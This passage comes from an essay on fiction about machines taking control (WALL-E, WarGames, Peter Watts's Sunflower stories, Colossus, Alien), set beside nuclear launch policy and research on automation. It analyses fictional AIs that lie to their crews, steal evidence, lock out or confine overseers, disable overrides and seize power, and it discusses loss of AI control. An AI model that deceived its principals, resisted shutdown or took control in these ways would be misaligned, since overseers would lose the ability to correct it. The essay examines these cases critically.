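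Kaplan thinks Reagan was asking whether someone could break into the military's most sensitive computers. That question concerns David's part of the plot and has little to do with whether officials should have removed the missile crews.

### What NSDD-145 covered

Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 145, *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security*, on 17 September 1984. It warns that foreign countries, terrorists and criminals could exploit computers and communications networks. It made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, the national manager for protecting those systems. The public text, which has one passage deleted, does not mention the film, missile crews or who may launch.

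That counts against a larger claim about the film's influence, made by David Scott Lewis, a hacker who was one of the models for David Lightman. He told MEL Magazine that after Reagan saw the film, "more humans were put in the loop". He offers no evidence for this, and the directive contains none.

Kaplan writes that Reagan's question set off the studies that led to NSDD-145. An early draft in the CIA's files, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), makes this plausible but doesn't prove it. According to its routing sheet, a member of the National Security Council staff had gathered a small group to rewrite a 1977 directive on protecting telecommunications. The group first met on 29 August 1983, less than three months after the White House meeting, and worked from a draft by the NSA. The CIA officer who filled in the sheet noted that adding computers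 had significantly changed the directive's scope and that the NSA's role was controversial.

The timing fits Kaplan's account, and a rewrite prompted by the film would be expected to add computers. But neither the draft nor the sheet mentions the film, and the NSA had its own reasons for wanting computers included. Kaplan writes that a small group of scientists and spies had been worrying about the problem for more than a decade. The film probably brought their concern to a President's attention for the first time.

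One of those scientists, Willis Ware, had also helped with the script. Ware was a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and had warned in 1967 that anyone with the right skills could break into a networked computer. When Lasker and Parkes asked him whether a teenager could reach NORAD's computer by telephone, he told them that officers sometimes left a connection open so they could work from home at weekends.

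In the opening chapter of *Dark Territory*, excerpted by Barnes & Noble, Kaplan writes that this was the first time an American president or White House directive had discussed what people later called cyber warfare. Congressman Jack Brooks thought the directive gave the NSA too much power over Americans' computers, and he soon got Congress to pass a law overriding it. The arrangements the directive set up were working by October 1986, when its senior group, the Systems Security Steering Group, issued the *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information*. MEL Magazine therefore goes too far in reporting that privacy concerns prevented the directive's security committee from ever forming.

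The film influenced Congress more directly. Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL Magazine that committees watched clips from it while considering the first federal laws against hacking. Weinberg denies that any film changed Reagan's policy on nuclear weapons, arguing that the President had formed his views before he saw the films.

### Who may launch now

McKittrick's proposal would remove the people between a President's order and the missiles, an issue NSDD-145 did not address. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time the two countries' leaders had said so jointly, but the statement was political and included no way to verify compliance. It also covers only the decision, so it is compatible with McKittrick's plan, in which the President decides and the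 computer carries out the order.

Two American policy statements would rule out replacing the silo officers with WOPR. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Defense Department promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a President's decision to use nuclear weapons. Congress included a similar principle in the defence authorisation act for 2025, that artificial intelligence should not compromise the requirement for human action in carrying out such a decision.

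The act states a principle, however, but sets no penalty for breaking it. A stricter bill introduced in 2023 would have denied federal money to any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control, but that Congress didn't pass it. In late 2025 the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using artificial intelligence in nuclear command systems. It also called for human control, but such resolutions don't bind nuclear-armed states.

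## "WALL-E" (2008): a captain with nothing to do

In *WarGames*, the computers in the missile silos will carry out their last instructions if they lose contact with headquarters. The autopilot in *WALL-E*, an animated film Pixar released in June 2008, has been carrying out its last instructions for 695 years. The man who gave them is long dead, and no human aboard knows they exist.

The title character is a small robot that compacts rubbish on an abandoned Earth. A corporation called Buy N Large had come to own every company and government, and its customers' waste made the planet unlivable. In 2105 it sent people into space on luxury liners for a planned five-year cruise while robots cleaned up. When the story begins, WALL-E is the last of these robots still working. It follows a probe called EVE back to the company's flagship, the *Axiom*.

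### Day 255,642

The *Axiom*'s autopilot, AUTO, is a ship's wheel with a red eye at its centre and hangs from rails in the ceiling of the bridge. It runs the ship while the captain, McCrea, sleeps until half past twelve. When McCrea gets up, he asks for a status report, from the reactor's temperature to the jacuzzi's acidity, and the ship's computer answers "unchanged" every time.

The captain is annoyed that AUTO let him miss the morning announcements, which he calls the one thing he gets to do on the ship. So he winds the artificial sun back to morning and makes the announcements anyway. It is day 255,642, the 700th anniversary of the five-year cruise. He starts to say that the passengers' forefathers would be proud, then loses heart as he realises that everyone is doing exactly what the forefathers did.

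McCrea knows less about his ship than Bowman and Poole, the caretakers in *2001*, who toured theirs and studied its circuits. He has to ask AUTO what a flashing button on his console is for. When an instruction manual slides out, he tries talking to it until AUTO opens the cover for him.

The passengers ride in hovering chairs, each with a screen a few inches from the face. Two men chat by video while floating side by side. When a passenger called John falls out of his chair, he can't stand up, and a robot tells him to stay still until help arrives. The chairs follow lines on the floor, as the cleaning robots do. Pixar quotes the production designer, Ralph Eggleston, as saying that aboard the *Axiom* "the passengers don't have to think".

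Portraits of the earlier captains hang in McCrea's cabin. Each man is rounder and softer than the one before, and AUTO appears behind each one, a little nearer each time. McCrea sees the pattern only while arguing with AUTO. IMDb's *WALL·E*, a page of dialogue from the film, describes him turning and noticing the autopilot "looming closer" behind his predecessors. He looks over his shoulder and sees AUTO right behind him too. The earlier captains probably didn't notice the change, because each knew the ship only as it was in his own time.

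### Directive A113

EVE returns with a green seedling, the first any probe has found. Under the company's original plan, the captain puts the plant in a detector and the ship takes itself home. AUTO has a small robot, GO-4, steal the plant first. AUTO then scans EVE in front of McCrea, truthfully reports that she contains no specimen, and lies that her memory is faulty. McCrea is privately relieved that nothing has to change.

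But WALL-E has left a lump of dirt in the captain's hand. The captain asks the computer to analyse it, and stays up asking about the sea, farms and dancing. When EVE recovers the plant and brings it to him, he plays back her recordings of Earth and sees a brown wasteland with no grass. He waters the seedling, thinks that it only needed someone to look after it, and decides to go back.

AUTO says they can't return to Earth and that the reason is classified. McCrea orders it to explain, and after a pause it obeys. Unlike HAL, which never told Bowman what it knew about their mission, AUTO reveals its secret to the first captain who demands it. No earlier captain had a reason to ask, because no probe had ever found anything.

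The secret is a video message to the autopilots from 2110. Shelby Forthright, the company's chief executive, announces that the clean-up has failed and that rising toxicity has made life on Earth unsustainable. It will be easier, he says, for everyone to stay in space than to fix the problem. He issues "override directive A113", which tells the autopilots to take control of everything and never return to Earth. Then he puts on a gas mask and runs. (The number is an in-joke. Typeset in the Future's *WALL·E*, a detailed study of the film's design by Dave Addey, traces it to a classroom at the California Institute of the Arts where several Pixar film-makers studied.)

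McCrea points out that the message is nearly 700 years old and that the plant proves Forthright wrong. AUTO calls this irrelevant and tells him he will survive on the *Axiom*. McCrea shouts, "I don't want to survive. I want to live," and orders the ship home. AUTO has GO-4 seize the plant, cuts off communications and confines the captain to his quarters.

McCrea rewires his console to broadcast an appeal to EVE and WALL-E, then lures AUTO down with a projected image of the plant and grabs the robot. During the fight AUTO tilts the ship, and thousands of passengers slide out of their chairs. McCrea stands up while the soundtrack plays *Also sprach Zarathustra*, which accompanies leaps in human evolution in *2001*. He flips a switch on AUTO from automatic to manual, and its red eye fades.

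The override switch works as soon as McCrea touches it. M-5 disabled its own override, and shutting down WOPR would have launched the missiles, but AUTO's override had apparently worked for seven centuries. Until then, no captain of the *Axiom* had wanted to use it, and by McCrea's time the captain could not stand up to reach it either.

### An order that nobody can cancel

Forthright based the ban on conditions on Earth in 2110, which could change, but he set no end date or exceptions and gave nobody aboard the power to lift it. He also hid it from the captains, who might have asked for a review. After he and his company were gone, no one had clear authority to cancel it.

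AUTO hears nothing more for 695 years and treats the order as still in force. But it can't tell from the silence whether the order still stands, because it would also hear nothing if the company no longer existed.

Forthright also left the earlier plan running. For centuries the *Axiom* has kept sending out probes to look for plants, even though its autopilot has orders to ignore such evidence. The manual still has instructions for what to do if a probe succeeds. The detector will still take the ship home automatically, so AUTO has to steal the plant because refusing to steer wouldn't be enough. Real organisations end up with contradictory rules in much the same way, since issuing a new rule is easier than tracking down every procedure that relied on the old one.

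Forthright could have told the autopilots to stay away until a probe found a living plant, a condition the ship was already equipped to check. This would have been safer than an expiry date. If the ban had lapsed after ten years while the air was still toxic, the ship might have brought its passengers home to die.

AUTO could make a good argument against returning to Earth, but never does. One seedling is weak evidence that thousands of people who can barely stand could feed themselves on a planet with violent sandstorms and no other visible greenery. McCrea overstates the case when he calls the plant "living proof". But if the *Axiom* can take off again, going to look is a fairly cautious step, and AUTO's order would forbid anyone from ever taking it.

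### Is AUTO at fault?

AUTO looks like a villain. Typeset in the Future calls its red eye a direct reference to HAL and notes that both machines see through a fish-eye lens. AUTO's flat voice comes from MacInTalk, the speech program used to introduce the Apple Macintosh in 1984, while the sound designer Ben Burtt voiced most of the other robots.

The director, Andrew Stanton, has described the film's debt to *2001* only in general terms. In Movie Mom's *Director Andrew Stanton on ‘Wall?E’* (2008), he calls *WALL-E* a love letter to the films that affected him between 1968 and 1982. He names *2001* first but doesn't mention HAL. He told Metro Silicon Valley that Pixar uses references to other films only where they are "organically in place", because they can distract the audience from the story.

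Addey argues that AUTO only looks like the villain and is really a machine that follows its programming too literally. He also finds it "eerily similar" to HAL, whose instructions contradicted each other. That comparison goes too far, because HAL breaks down, while AUTO shows no strain and follows Forthright's orders.

Literal obedience explains why AUTO won't return to Earth. It is a weaker excuse for the lie about EVE's memory, or for having GO-4 put the plant in an escape pod set to self-destruct. AUTO also electrocutes WALL-E. Forthright's instruction to take control of everything might authorize much of this, but AUTO also throws the passengers across a deck after telling McCrea that the ship would keep people alive.

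How much blame AUTO deserves depends on whether it could have acted differently. Daniel Dennett's test for HAL was whether it could still respond to reasons and new evidence. AUTO doesn't dispute that the plant is alive, but it gives that fact no weight against an order. A human officer who did the same would deserve blame, because he could have asked what the order was for. The film gives little sign that AUTO can ask this, apart from the pause before it plays the message. If Buy N Large built an autopilot that can't, the company is mainly at fault.

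Forthright seems most to blame. His fear and haste partly excuse a bad emergency order, but he made it permanent and hid it from the people who would live under it. Lewis Mumford's worry about losing people who might disobey applies better to AUTO than to M-5. A human crew with the same secret order would probably have broken it within seven centuries, if only because they were homesick.

### Dependence through comfort

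Cutie had to bar two men from the control room, but nobody on the *Axiom* needed to lock anyone out until Captain McCrea gave an order that mattered. The company had advertised that its hovering chairs made walking unnecessary, and passengers used them.

In Groucho Reviews' *Andrew Stanton* (2008), Stanton says he reached this idea by working backwards from a lonely robot that collects rubbish. The rubbish had to come from somewhere, so he made people buy too much. That suited his theme because he sees buying things as a way of distracting ourselves from living. He told Movie Mom that people can be more robotic than machines, depending on how they live. He first imagined humans who had changed so much that they no longer spoke a recognisable language. Later he made them "big babies" who had no reason to grow up.

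Each step towards this life could have been reasonable. A chair that carries a tired person does no harm, and neither does an autopilot that handles a quiet night. But as a result, McCrea is a backup in name only, and the passengers aren't backups at all. Their situation goes beyond the out-of-the-loop problem, because the people on the *Axiom* never had the skills. Neither did their parents, so nobody can teach the skills or even miss them.

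Their dependence is surprisingly easy to disturb. When WALL-E accidentally breaks the screen of a passenger named Mary, she looks up and notices that the ship has a pool. McCrea begins the story unable to open a book and is soon rewiring his console. His recovery is charming but hard to believe, since determination alone would not let a man stand on legs that had never carried his weight. The film is more convincing when it shows how people become dependent.

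Whoever is in charge of the ship also controls the passengers' chairs. When McCrea starts the return procedure, the chairs carry confused passengers out of their cabins and hold them in rows on the deck. He never asks whether they want to go to Earth. They cheer when they see him stand, but command has passed from a machine to one man, and they have no more say in it than before.

### The criticism about fat bodies

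Many critics admired the satire of the passengers, but Daniel Engber called it simple-minded in Slate's *Fat-E*. He argued that the film treats fatness and ecological ruin as symptoms of the same disease, and that this works only for viewers who already believe that fat people are weak-willed, lazy and stupid. He also thought the link was factually wrong, because obesity in the United States is most common among the poorest people, who consume less than the thin and wealthy. A reviewer who called the film "an utter delight" in the blog post *Wall-E* (2008) still regretted its "rampant fat-phobia".

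Engber's scientific argument was that DNA explains as much as 80 per cent of the variation in people's weight, so habits matter much less than the film suggests. Grist, an environmental magazine, correctly replied that the figure applies only among people living in the same environment. If everyone aboard the *Axiom* spends every day in a chair drinking meals from a cup, genes may account for most of the differences in weight between passengers, but the chairs and cups could still make the whole population far heavier than its ancestors.

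That answers the point about genes but not the one about ridicule. Stanton told Movie Mom that he had no "obesity agenda", and the plot includes a medical excuse for the passengers' bodies. A recorded greeting from Forthright blames low gravity for "slight bone loss" and recommends the ship's jogging track. McCrea, who didn't know the ship had a track, looks at his legs. The passengers are also kind, and brave in a crisis. Mary and John let go of their chairs to catch a group of falling toddlers.

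Still, Engber seems right about how the images work. The row of portraits uses each captain's size to show how much control the captains have lost, and viewers understand it instantly because they already associate fatness with idleness. The film then shows the captain's recovery by having him stand up, which is an awkward symbol for anyone who can't. The story didn't need either device. Dependence on AUTO is a matter of lost skill and curiosity, and a thin captain who tried to talk to a book would have made the same point.

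## Peter Watts's Sunflower stories (2009 onward): a crew woken only when the computer needs help

Unlike the *Axiom*, which never needed Captain McCrea, the starship in Peter Watts's Sunflower stories has a computer designed to need its crew occasionally. The ship, the *Eriophora*, is a converted asteroid that leaves Earth in the 23rd century to build wormhole gates that let later travellers cross the galaxy faster than light. Its computer, the Chimp, runs everything and wakes a few of the roughly 30,000 people hibernating aboard when it meets a problem it can't judge.

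Watts, a former marine biologist, began the series with "The Island" (2009), which won the 2010 Hugo Award for best novelette, according to his *PW online CV*. "Hotshot" and "Giants" followed in 2014, and a short novel, *The Freeze-Frame Revolution*, in 2018. In a note reposted on Bookmate, Watts calls "The Island" both a standalone story and one episode in a series that runs to the end of time. He wrote the episodes out of order, and JJ, who reviewed the 2018 book for the fan site File 770, suggests starting with "Hotshot". Goodreads lists another piece, "Hitchhiker", as unfinished, and Watts told *Lightspeed* magazine that he was writing a follow-up to the 2018 book.

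### Sixty-six million years on call

Sunday Ahzmundin narrates *The Freeze-Frame Revolution* and "The Island", which is set much later in the voyage. StoryBundle's *The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* reproduces the opening, in which she describes a game she used to play, measuring the trip by imagining that the ship was travelling back through history. The Chimp woke nobody until the seventh gate, almost 6,000 years into the mission. By the end of the first lap of the Milky Way, the ship had built 5,000 gates and the game had reached the Stone Age. By the time of the crew's mutiny, the ship had made 32 laps and built more than 100,000 gates over 66 million years, and the game had reached the end of the dinosaurs.

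Only 300 of the first 5,000 gates needed people on deck. Robots fly ahead to build each gate, and the *Eriophora* then passes through it at about a fifth of the speed of light. The ship can't slow down, because the opening wormhole releases a storm of radiation. Letson explains in *Russell Letson reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* that strange and sometimes hostile things also come out of the gates. The crew call these things gremlins.

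### Why the Chimp is stupid

The Chimp's designers limited its intelligence on purpose. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. The mission will outlast every government on Earth, so whatever runs the ship has to keep the same goal for millions of years.
2. A computer as clever as a person might reconsider the goal in that time. A more limited one should stick to it.
3. A limited computer will sometimes face a question it can't answer, so the ship needs people to supply the missing judgement.
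4. People change their minds too. If they sleep nearly all the time and wake in small groups for a few days, they have little chance to change the mission.

Letson describes the Chimp as "deliberately dumbed-down for an AI", and a reader's review on BookWyrm says its makers wanted it dumb enough to rely on human help. It still calculates tirelessly, forgets nothing, and can see and hear almost everywhere, but it struggles with situations its instructions don't cover.

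The designers needed hibernation anyway, since nobody could live through such a voyage awake. They also guarded against the crew more directly, by breeding, educating and conditioning them for the mission and adjusting their brains to suit it.

This reverses the arrangement in *2001*, where HAL was supposed to take command if no person could. On the *Eriophora*, the Chimp asks people for help when it can't cope, but nobody trusts them with control, even though they are capable. When Watts posted "The Island" online for award voters in a blog post, *Hand Jobs for Hugo* (2010), one reader commented that he liked this reversal of the usual story, in which humans try to outsmart a superintelligent computer.

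Limiting the Chimp's intelligence probably makes it less likely to abandon the mission, but it doesn't make the crew much safer. A computer doesn't need to be very intelligent to harm people who are asleep in its care. The Chimp also decides when to wake the crew, so it can ask for help only with problems it recognises, and recognising them takes some of the judgement it lacks.

### The flickering star

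In the opening of "The Island", which StoryBundle also reproduces, the Chimp wakes Sunday ahead of schedule because a red dwarf star near the next building site is flickering in a regular pattern, as though something were signalling. On the bridge she finds Dix, a young man who has just told her he is her son. According to Writing Atlas' *The Island*, the Chimp has apparently raised him.

Sunday suggests turning a hundred construction robots into a makeshift telescope. Dix objects that this would take too much away from the build, and the Chimp agrees with him. She tells it to consider the risk from anything powerful enough to control a star. It says it doesn't have enough information to do that. She points out that it has none and suggests they get some. The Chimp says "Okay" and reassigns the robots.

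The Chimp can calculate how much work will be lost by diverting the robots. It has no figure for the danger, so it leaves the danger out, in effect treating it as zero. Sunday sees that an unknown danger is a reason to look. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the survey takes a tenth of the work of building a gate, and that losing the ship would mean a thousand future gates never get built. The survey is then worth doing if its chance of saving the ship is more than 1 in 10,000.

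Sunday tells Dix that the Chimp may run the ship but is stupid, and that "sometimes you've just got to spell things out." This surprises Dix, who has a direct link to the Chimp, finds conversation slow, and raised the objection about resources before the Chimp did. All this makes him a poor backup. A backup is most useful if it doesn't fail in the same way as the original, and someone who learned to think from the computer will probably miss what the computer misses.

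### Whether to spare the Island

The signal comes from a living thing that the crew call the Island. The Chicago Tribune, quoted by the publisher Tachyon Publications, describes it as "a living membrane surrounding a star". It asks the crew to build the gate somewhere else, because the planned one would kill it. The Chimp opposes moving the gate because its job is to carry out the mission, not to negotiate with aliens. Sunday argues that the creature is innocent and harmless, and she eventually gets her way.

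As the ship races towards the new gate, another being in its path signals it to stop. The ship can't stop, and it kills the being. The Island had chosen the new site so that the crew would destroy its enemy.

This ending doesn't show that the Chimp was right, though it makes Sunday look foolish. Moving the gate was the better choice on the evidence she had, because the Chimp's plan would have knowingly killed the Island and she didn't know that hers would kill anything. She mistakenly assumed that the Island was harmless because it was in danger. She had taught the Chimp to find out about an unknown before acting, and she could have applied the same rule to the Island's motives.

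She probably trusted it partly because her job had made her lonely. The story opens with her complaining to the people who use the gates that none of them has ever thanked the crew or even said hello. Someone that lonely is badly placed to judge the first stranger who speaks to her. Di Filippo (2018), in *Paul Di Filippo Reviews The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts*, praises the later book because its premise is essential to its characters' unusual states of mind. This applies to "The Island" too, since the designers brought people along for their judgement but made them live in conditions that would distort it.

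### A mutiny a few days at a time

The crew had tried to overthrow the Chimp millions of years earlier, in *The Freeze-Frame Revolution*. According to Publishers Weekly, Sunday searches for a missing crewmate while dealing with Lian, a colleague traumatised when something from a gate damaged the ship. Lian dies, and Sunday learns that other people have disappeared. JJ writes that the crew have also caught the Chimp lying to them.

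The sleep schedule makes it harder for plotters to find allies, agree on a plan and carry it out together unnoticed. Tachyon Publications says the crew are awake "one day in a million". Over 66 million years that would come to 66 years, so Sunday, who has hardly aged, must have been awake for much less.

Even meeting an ally is difficult. If 6 per cent of 100,000 gates needed people, there have been about 6,000 shifts. With five people on each, that is 30,000 wakings, an average of one per crew member over the voyage. If the Chimp chose people at random, almost nobody would wake often enough to plot anything. Sunday wakes many times, so the Chimp must keep using some of the same people, which gives them a chance to conspire.

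Letson describes their methods. They map unknown and forbidden parts of the ship, and look for places where the Chimp can't see or hear. They leave messages for people who may not wake for thousands of years, disguised as graffiti, games, pieces of music or jokes. This exploits the limit that the designers built in. The Chimp can compare a tune with every other tune in its memory, but deciding whether the composer meant something by it takes judgement. (Tachyon printed some of the book's letters in red to mark bonus content, so readers can hunt for a hidden message too.)

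The long gaps between shifts mostly help the Chimp, which can use them to go over every clue by brute force. The plotters sleep through the gaps, so they lose little time by waiting, but their plans depend on a note staying where they left it and on the right person waking up to read it.

Each member of the crew has very little bargaining power, because the crew are redundant in the engineering sense. Most gates need no people, and when the Chimp does need human judgement, it has thousands of others to wake if one person refuses. A strike would work only if nearly everyone joined it, and most of them will never meet.

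The mutiny doesn't remove the Chimp for good. In "The Island", Sunday wakes to find it still in control, as it "is always in control". Athens, in *Clarkesworld #96, September 2014*, explains that in "Giants" the whole crew hates someone who opposed the mutiny and calls that person the ship's "sock puppet". This person and an old opponent must work together to survive. The story is apparently in Watts's collection *Fold Catastrophes*, published in September 2026, whose blurb from Tachyon Publications mentions a gate-building ship that hides inside an ice giant while it passes through a red giant star.

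### Loyalty or manipulation?

Before the mutiny, Sunday is on better terms with the Chimp than her crewmates are. She talks to it in ways they don't, and hopes it is freer than its designers intended. She remembers a time when it seemed to play, until it reached some limit in its growth and became "a happy stunted being". Letson thinks she is projecting, since she has also rebelled against a life that other people designed for her.

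There are good reasons to call the friendship manipulation, since the Chimp lies to the crew, watches them through their own eyes and decides when they are awake and whom they meet. But manipulating someone usually takes some understanding of them, and the Chimp's designers gave it little of that. Tachyon's description of it as an enemy that "honestly, only wants what's best for you" may be true. The Chimp could wish the crew well and still lie to them whenever the mission required it.

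The people who planned the voyage bear more of the blame. They made the Chimp, and they bred and trained Sunday to suit the mission. Her affection for the Chimp seems real, but they had left her little chance to feel otherwise. Her loyalty mostly fades as she uncovers what has happened to the missing people, and she comes to plot against the Chimp herself. This suggests that her loyalty was sincere but depended on her not knowing what the Chimp had kept from her.

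By the time of "The Island" she is wary. When she realises that Dix's link to the Chimp is still active, she forces a smile and gives him a harmless explanation of why the crew like to talk. She also finds it laughable to call the Chimp obedient. Yet it does what she asks about the robots, because it still can't tell a good argument from a bad one without her help.

### A mission with nobody left to end it

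The mission is supposed to end when Earth sends a recall order. According to monochrome.sutic.nu's *The Freeze-Frame Revolution by Peter Watts* (2019), Earth seems to be long gone, so the Chimp keeps going and won't let anyone off. Unlike AUTO's obsolete order in *WALL-E*, which had no end date, the *Eriophora*'s mission has an ending, but it depends on people who may have died out tens of millions of years ago. In "The Island," as quoted on Goodreads, Sunday says that "there may one day be failure, but there is no finish line."

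The designers could have reversed the rule, so that the mission ended unless Earth renewed it. Distance wouldn't have prevented this, because light crosses the Milky Way in about 100,000 years, and after a million years of silence the Chimp could reasonably have concluded that no renewal was coming. But the designers may have wanted the mission to continue even if Earth went silent. JJ describes the ship as a last-ditch effort by people on a poisoned planet, who couldn't be sure that anyone would be left to send an order. If they meant the gates for whoever came later, the ship would have no reason to stop when Earth went silent.

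The Chimp's persistence is easier to defend than AUTO's because the evidence on the *Eriophora* is mixed, whereas AUTO ignored a living plant that contradicted its order. Some gates stay dark. Others let out ships that look a little like human ones, and things that Sunday can't believe were ever human. Nobody aboard can tell whether those using the gates are the people the mission was for.

The main flaw in the mission's design is that it separates the power to carry out the goal from the ability to question it. The Chimp's designers limited it so that it couldn't ask whether the work is still worth doing, and the crew, who can ask, have no authority to stop. This keeps the goal fixed even if it stops making sense.

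The crew have the best claim to decide, since the founders are dead and the travellers don't answer. They also do the work, and nobody recruited them. Another reader commenting on *Hand Jobs for Hugo* thought the story showed how a scientific mission could turn into "a kind of slave labor work crew". That seems fair, except that the crew were bred for the job and so were never free.

The mutineers, though, would be a small group deciding for nearly 30,000 sleepers, some of whom may still believe in the mission. The fair thing would be to wake them all and hold a vote, but the Chimp controls who wakes, so the mutineers would have to defeat it first.

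## What the seven stories share, and how real backup operators fare

Across the seven works, the four questions about control have these answers.

| Work | Who gave the machine control? | On what ground does it claim authority? | What is left for the crew? | How does control return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Reason" (1941) | The station's owners planned to, but Cutie takes it early | The will of the Master, and its own superiority | Food, clothing and shelter | It doesn't |
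| "The Ultimate Computer" (1968) | Starfleet, for a trial | It will keep people safe by replacing them in space | Watching, for the 20 still aboard | Kirk argues M-5 into shutting down |
| *2001* (1968) | The mission's planners | Its perfect record and the mission; in the novel, also an emergency rule | Checks, repairs and television appearances | Bowman disconnects HAL |
| "The Inquest" (1968) | A corporation, which gives Calder a pilot's job | The superiority of androids | Command of the ship and a share of the flying | Pirx gives no order, Calder's plan fails and the human pilots fly home |
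| *WarGames* (1983) | Officials, after too many officers fail a test | None, since it is playing a game | The decision to launch, but not the launching | WOPR finds it can't win and stops |
| *WALL-E* (2008) | The head of Buy N Large | A secret order from 2110 | The morning announcements | McCrea flips a switch |
| Sunflower stories (2009 onward) | The mission's designers | The mission | Problems the Chimp can't judge | It doesn't, though Sunday wins some arguments |

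### Who hands over control

In five of the seven works, an institution puts the machine in charge before anything goes wrong. "Reason" comes close, because the owners built Cutie to run the station and it only starts early. "The Inquest" is the real exception, because Calder works under a human commander and wants more jobs for androids.

What the machine does next varies more. M-5 disables its override, HAL stretches an emergency rule, and WOPR searches for launch codes that nobody gave it. AUTO and the Chimp hardly need to take any power, because Forthright had told the autopilots to take control of everything, and the Chimp's designers let it decide who wakes up. In these two works, the trouble comes mainly from the terms on which the machines were given control, which nobody aboard can change.

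*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition the owners of Solar Station #5 seem to have lost nothing, since they still get their steady beam. But the paper also counts being unable to change a goal as a loss of control, and the owners could not get Cutie to move the beam. It adds that one group may have control where another has lost it, and that people can lose control at one level and keep it at another. McCrea can reset the *Axiom*'s artificial sun but not its destination, and Sunday can get a gate moved but can't get the Chimp to stop building gates.

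### What the machines say for themselves

Cutie, HAL and Calder all argue from competence, and McKittrick makes the same argument for WOPR. The argument is partly true in every case. Cutie holds the beam better than the men could, and HAL does run the ship. So the dispute is usually about how the machine will do on an unusual day, when the backup is meant to be useful, rather than on an ordinary one.

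A machine can't use an order to persuade its crew while it is hiding that order from them. HAL never mentions its secret when it locks Bowman out. AUTO first steals the plant and lies about EVE's memory, and reveals its order only when McCrea insists. In both films the order later explains the machine's behaviour to the audience, but it persuades no one on the ship.

### One person, usually with help

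People regain control in five of the works, and the table lists one person or machine as responsible each time. But only Bowman manages it alone. Kirk needs Wesley to hold his fire, Pirx has help from Burns, and David needs Falken to get the general to listen. WALL-E and EVE do much of McCrea's work. Films and short stories need a main character, so the lone rescuer is weak evidence that anyone believes one person could regain control alone.

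In one of the two exceptions, Powell and Donovan stop wanting the station back once they have seen the readings. In the other, the *Eriophora*'s crew want control but fail to get it.

Only Bowman and McCrea succeed by a route that the designers provided. A working off switch would end a story early, so this pattern is weak evidence of how often real overrides fail.

### "Colossus" and "Alien"

D.F. Jones's novel *Colossus* (1966) and its film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), take the handover in *WarGames* further. The United States puts a computer in charge of its nuclear missiles. The computer links up with its Soviet counterpart, and the two use the weapons to make the world obey them. They prevent war, as their makers wanted. The makers secretly try to regain control and fail. Because the machine displaces whole governments, the story has no crew that could win back its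 post.

In Ridley Scott's film *Alien* (1979), a cargo ship wakes its crew from hibernation to investigate a signal. One of them, Ellen Ripley, later finds a hidden order in the ship's computer. It says that the company wants an alien creature brought home for study and that the crew is "expendable". Engineers keep a spare because they may need it, but the company has decided that it won't need these people again. The science officer, who has been carrying out the order, turns out to be an android posing as a man, as Calder does. Ripley escapes by blowing up the ship, which ends the company's control but leaves her nothing to command.

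### Bainbridge's ironies

Most of the seven works assume that someone who has been sidelined can still do the job when it matters. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave the best-known reason to doubt this. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote about operators in industrial plants, with some examples from cockpits. Her argument runs as follows:

1. Designers who think people are unreliable automate whatever they can. They leave the operator an arbitrary collection of tasks that they couldn't work out how to automate.
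2. The operator now has to watch the system and, if it goes wrong, take over or call someone who can.
3. Taking over needs skill, which fades without use. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. A practised operator who has only been monitoring may have become a beginner again.
4. The operator takes over when something is already wrong. So the job needs more skill than usual just when the operator has less.
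5. The operator also lacks an up-to-date picture of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who must act at once has to manage without that.
6. Watching doesn't supply the picture either. Even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can watch for them, but then someone has to notice if the alarm fails.

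Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to keep them alert, but Bainbridge points out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

She also describes a problem that practice wouldn't solve. If engineers install a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the person can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Kirk's officers are in this position during M-5's first drill.

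Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need help, may need the most spending on training. Some invented figures show why. Suppose one machine fails on 1 flight in 100, and its pilots get enough practice to rescue 95 per cent of those flights. A better machine fails on 1 flight in 1,000, but its pilots are so out of practice that they rescue only half. Both lose 1 flight in 2,000, so passengers are no safer on the second machine even though it is ten times as reliable. Its out-of-practice pilots are still worth having, since without them it would lose twice as many flights.

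She mostly recommends practice. Operators could control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or train on simulators, although simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of. Where stopping is cheap and simple, the system should shut itself down, but neither an aircraft in flight nor the *Eriophora* can do that.

The paper is short, and its argument rests on other people's studies, some of them preliminary, and a few things Bainbridge had seen or heard about. In *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?*, Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues (2012) looked at case studies from three fields that depend on technology and found that the ironies persisted.

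### A laboratory test

Endsley and Kaber (1999) tested part of the argument in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*. Thirty people did a simulated control task at various levels of automation. The levels differed in whether the person or the computer watched the displays, thought of options, chose one and carried it out. The automation failed several times, and the researchers measured how well people coped.

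Automating the last stage, carrying out the chosen action, helped most while everything worked, but it also made people worse at recovering after a failure, as Bainbridge would have predicted. When the computer chose the action, people had less work and were more aware of what was going on, which fits her account less well. Apparently a person can give up some parts of a job without losing track of it.

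This makes the stories' all-or-nothing takeovers a poor guide to design, since engineers can choose which tasks to hand to the computer. Apollo commanders, for instance, kept control of the craft's sideways movement while the computer ran the throttle. But the experiment can't show how skill fades over years, because laboratory trials are too short.

### One pilot awake and one asleep

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed something close to a sleeping crew. On long flights, one pilot would stay at the controls during part of the cruise while the other slept, so that airlines could carry fewer pilots. European rules already let a pilot nap for up to 45 minutes, followed by 20 minutes to wake up properly. The proposed rest periods would last two hours or more.

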